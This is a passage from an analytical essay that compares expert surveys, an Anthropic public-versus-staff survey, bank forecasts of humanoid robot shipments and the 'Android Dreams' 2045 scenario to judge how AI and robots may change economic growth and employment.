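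The sample is small. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the research. Participants could win prizes for well-argued reasons but not for accurate forecasts, which nobody can check until 2030 or 2050.

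The combined probability distributions also give little information about explosive growth, because the researchers capped growth forecasts at 10% to limit the influence of outliers. Some AI experts had predicted growth well above that.

### Growth calculated from other answers

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey done for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. US workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, on average, while Anthropic staff expected 75%. The survey covered 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

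The researchers then put each person's answers into an economic model to calculate US growth in 2030. The median result was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for Anthropic staff.

By contrast, the public in Karger and colleagues' survey directly forecast GDP growth of 2.4% a year for 2025–2029. The samples and periods differ, but the method probably explains much of the gap. People who forecast GDP can start from recent growth and allow for delays, whereas a model calculates the growth their other beliefs would imply if its assumptions were right. Someone may expect AI to do a quarter of their job without having considered what that would mean for the whole economy. In the model, AI's abilities may also raise output faster than they would in real workplaces.

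Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference between the two groups. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Anthropic staff work mostly at computers, so their experience is a poor guide to how much time AI would save in roofing or nursing. As employees of an AI developer, they may also have a financial interest in AI's success. The 17.1% figure therefore seems to fit an economy of software companies better than one that still needs a lot of physical work.

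Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own job expected higher unemployment, and that this link was very similar in both groups. This suggests the groups disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues instead found that experts disagree mostly about the economic effects of highly capable AI.

Both findings could be right. Sacher and colleagues compared the public with employees of one AI company and asked about unemployment by 2030. Karger and colleagues looked at longer-term forecasts and found more disagreement within groups than between them. Two economists can agree that a robot will be able to do most factory work in 2030 but disagree about whether factories will have enough robots by 2050.

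### Bank forecasts and what makers shipped

Banks mostly forecast how many robots companies will sell. UBS expected 30,000 humanoid shipments worldwide in 2026, but Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the total will be about 54,000, or 80% above the forecast. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000, which looks closer, though it uses a narrower count.

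Fewer than one in five of the robots shipped in the first half of the year went to factories or warehouses, so those sales don't show that robots became useful faster than UBS expected.

Long-range forecasts are harder to compare because the banks count different things. Lichtenberg (2026), in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*, reports Bank of America's forecast. Citi published its own estimate, while the figures from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley come from Cone and McLoughlin (2025), in *Are humanoid robots creepy?*

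| Bank | Forecast | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 3 billion by 2060 | Humanoid robots in existence |
| Citi | 1.3 billion by 2035, 4 billion by 2050 | AI-controlled robots, including other kinds |
| Goldman Sachs | $38 billion by 2035 | Humanoid sales |
| Morgan Stanley | $5 trillion by mid-century | Humanoid market |

The spending that Goldman Sachs forecasts would buy about 1.6 million robots at the average 2025 price of $24,000, or 3.8 million if the price fell to $10,000. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million robots a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand takes off in 2027. Goldman Sachs therefore seems to expect either a later takeoff or a much weaker one.

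Bank of America's forecast of 3 billion humanoids in 2060 sounds more dramatic, but it covers a much longer period. Reaching that number from about 55,000 now would mean doubling the stock roughly every 2.2 years, far slower than recent growth in shipments. According to Lichtenberg, the bank expects demographics to drive demand.

If all 3 billion robots worked full time, they could do as much work as most of today's workers combined. But the comparison with cars suggests that many would belong to families, and these might sit idle for most of the day, as family cars do. A robot that mainly cooked and cleaned for its owners would also add little to measured GDP, which leaves out unpaid housework.

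Forecasts in dollars also don't measure how much work robots will do. If a robot's price halves, it can do the same work while adding only half as much to sales. A cheap robot that worked well could change the economy a great deal even if the market stayed smaller than the banks expect.

Banks earn money from share sales and trading, so they benefit when investors get excited about a new industry. This doesn't always inflate their forecasts, as UBS's shows. Robot makers benefit more directly. Cone and McLoughlin note that Musk's pay deal with Tesla reportedly won't pay out in full until the company sells a million humanoid robots.

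### A scenario for 2045

*Android Dreams*, an essay from November 2025, describes how robots might produce half of world GDP by 2045. In a launch post reproduced in *AI for robots future predictions*, its author predicts "EGI by 2031 and more robots than humans by 2045". The author previously worked on Tesla's Optimus and at Dyna Robotics, but says the essay uses only public information and independent research. *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario of rapid AI progress, partly inspired the essay.

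In the scenario, embodied general intelligence (EGI) arrives when a robot placed somewhere new can do most tasks about as well as an average person. Developers reach it by training large models on video, and the robots then keep learning at work. Each new use still takes practice, but data from the growing fleet makes later uses easier.

The essay also argues for the human shape on the grounds that video of people is the most plentiful record of physical work, and a robot with a similar body should be able to copy it more easily. This is plausible, but the match doesn't have to be close, since robot arms have also learned from data collected with handheld grippers and from robots with different bodies. Even in the scenario, companies keep buying cheap fixed arms for packing boxes and folding clothes.

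In this scenario, manufacturing becomes the only bottleneck once the software works. Humanoids go first to industry, construction and service counters, and later to homes. Chinese companies eventually make millions a week. Two million a week would be 104 million a year, more than ten times the 5 to 10 million that Denain and Rivière consider plausible at the end of 2030. The scenario allows more time to reach that level, and it covers the possibility that actuators could decide which country leads, but it doesn't explain how suppliers would make enough gearboxes.

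In the scenario, unemployment in the United States and China approaches 90%, while other continents lag decades behind in automation. People keep some jobs in teaching, health care, the arts and government because customers value human contact.

Robots could produce half of world GDP without an industrial explosion, because their share can rise even if total output grows slowly. Suppose people in 2045 produced as much as they do now and robots produced the same amount again. World output would have doubled in 19 years, which requires growth of about 3.7% a year, only slightly faster than the average since 1900. If people lost their jobs to robots and human output fell, growth could be even slower.

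The prediction in *Android Dreams* that robots will outnumber people is also far above the banks' estimates. Citi expects 4 billion AI-controlled robots in 2050, about half of today's world population. *Android Dreams* doesn't give a probability for each step, so it is best read as an account of what would have to go right for robots to spread that quickly.

### What a forecast adds to the evidence

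Expert forecasts aren't independent of the history and models they rely on. If an economist expects slow growth because factories took decades to electrify, counting that forecast as further evidence would count the history of electrification twice.

Forecasters can still put a number on questions that the evidence leaves open, such as how likely anyone is to build the automated industry that Binder describes. Economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance, which is one answer to part of that question. Their estimate would be more convincing if they had already been right about similar questions. Superforecasters have a proven record, but mostly on geopolitical questions, which is limited preparation for predicting the economy of 2050.

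Shorter-term forecasts can give forecasters a more relevant track record. In April 2026, alongside their study of robot production, Denain and Rivière released a series of robotics questions with Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts and scores them once the answers are known. Forecasters who do well on such questions over the next few years would deserve more weight on the longer-term ones. The most useful questions for judging economic change would be about how many hours of paid work robots do without human help.
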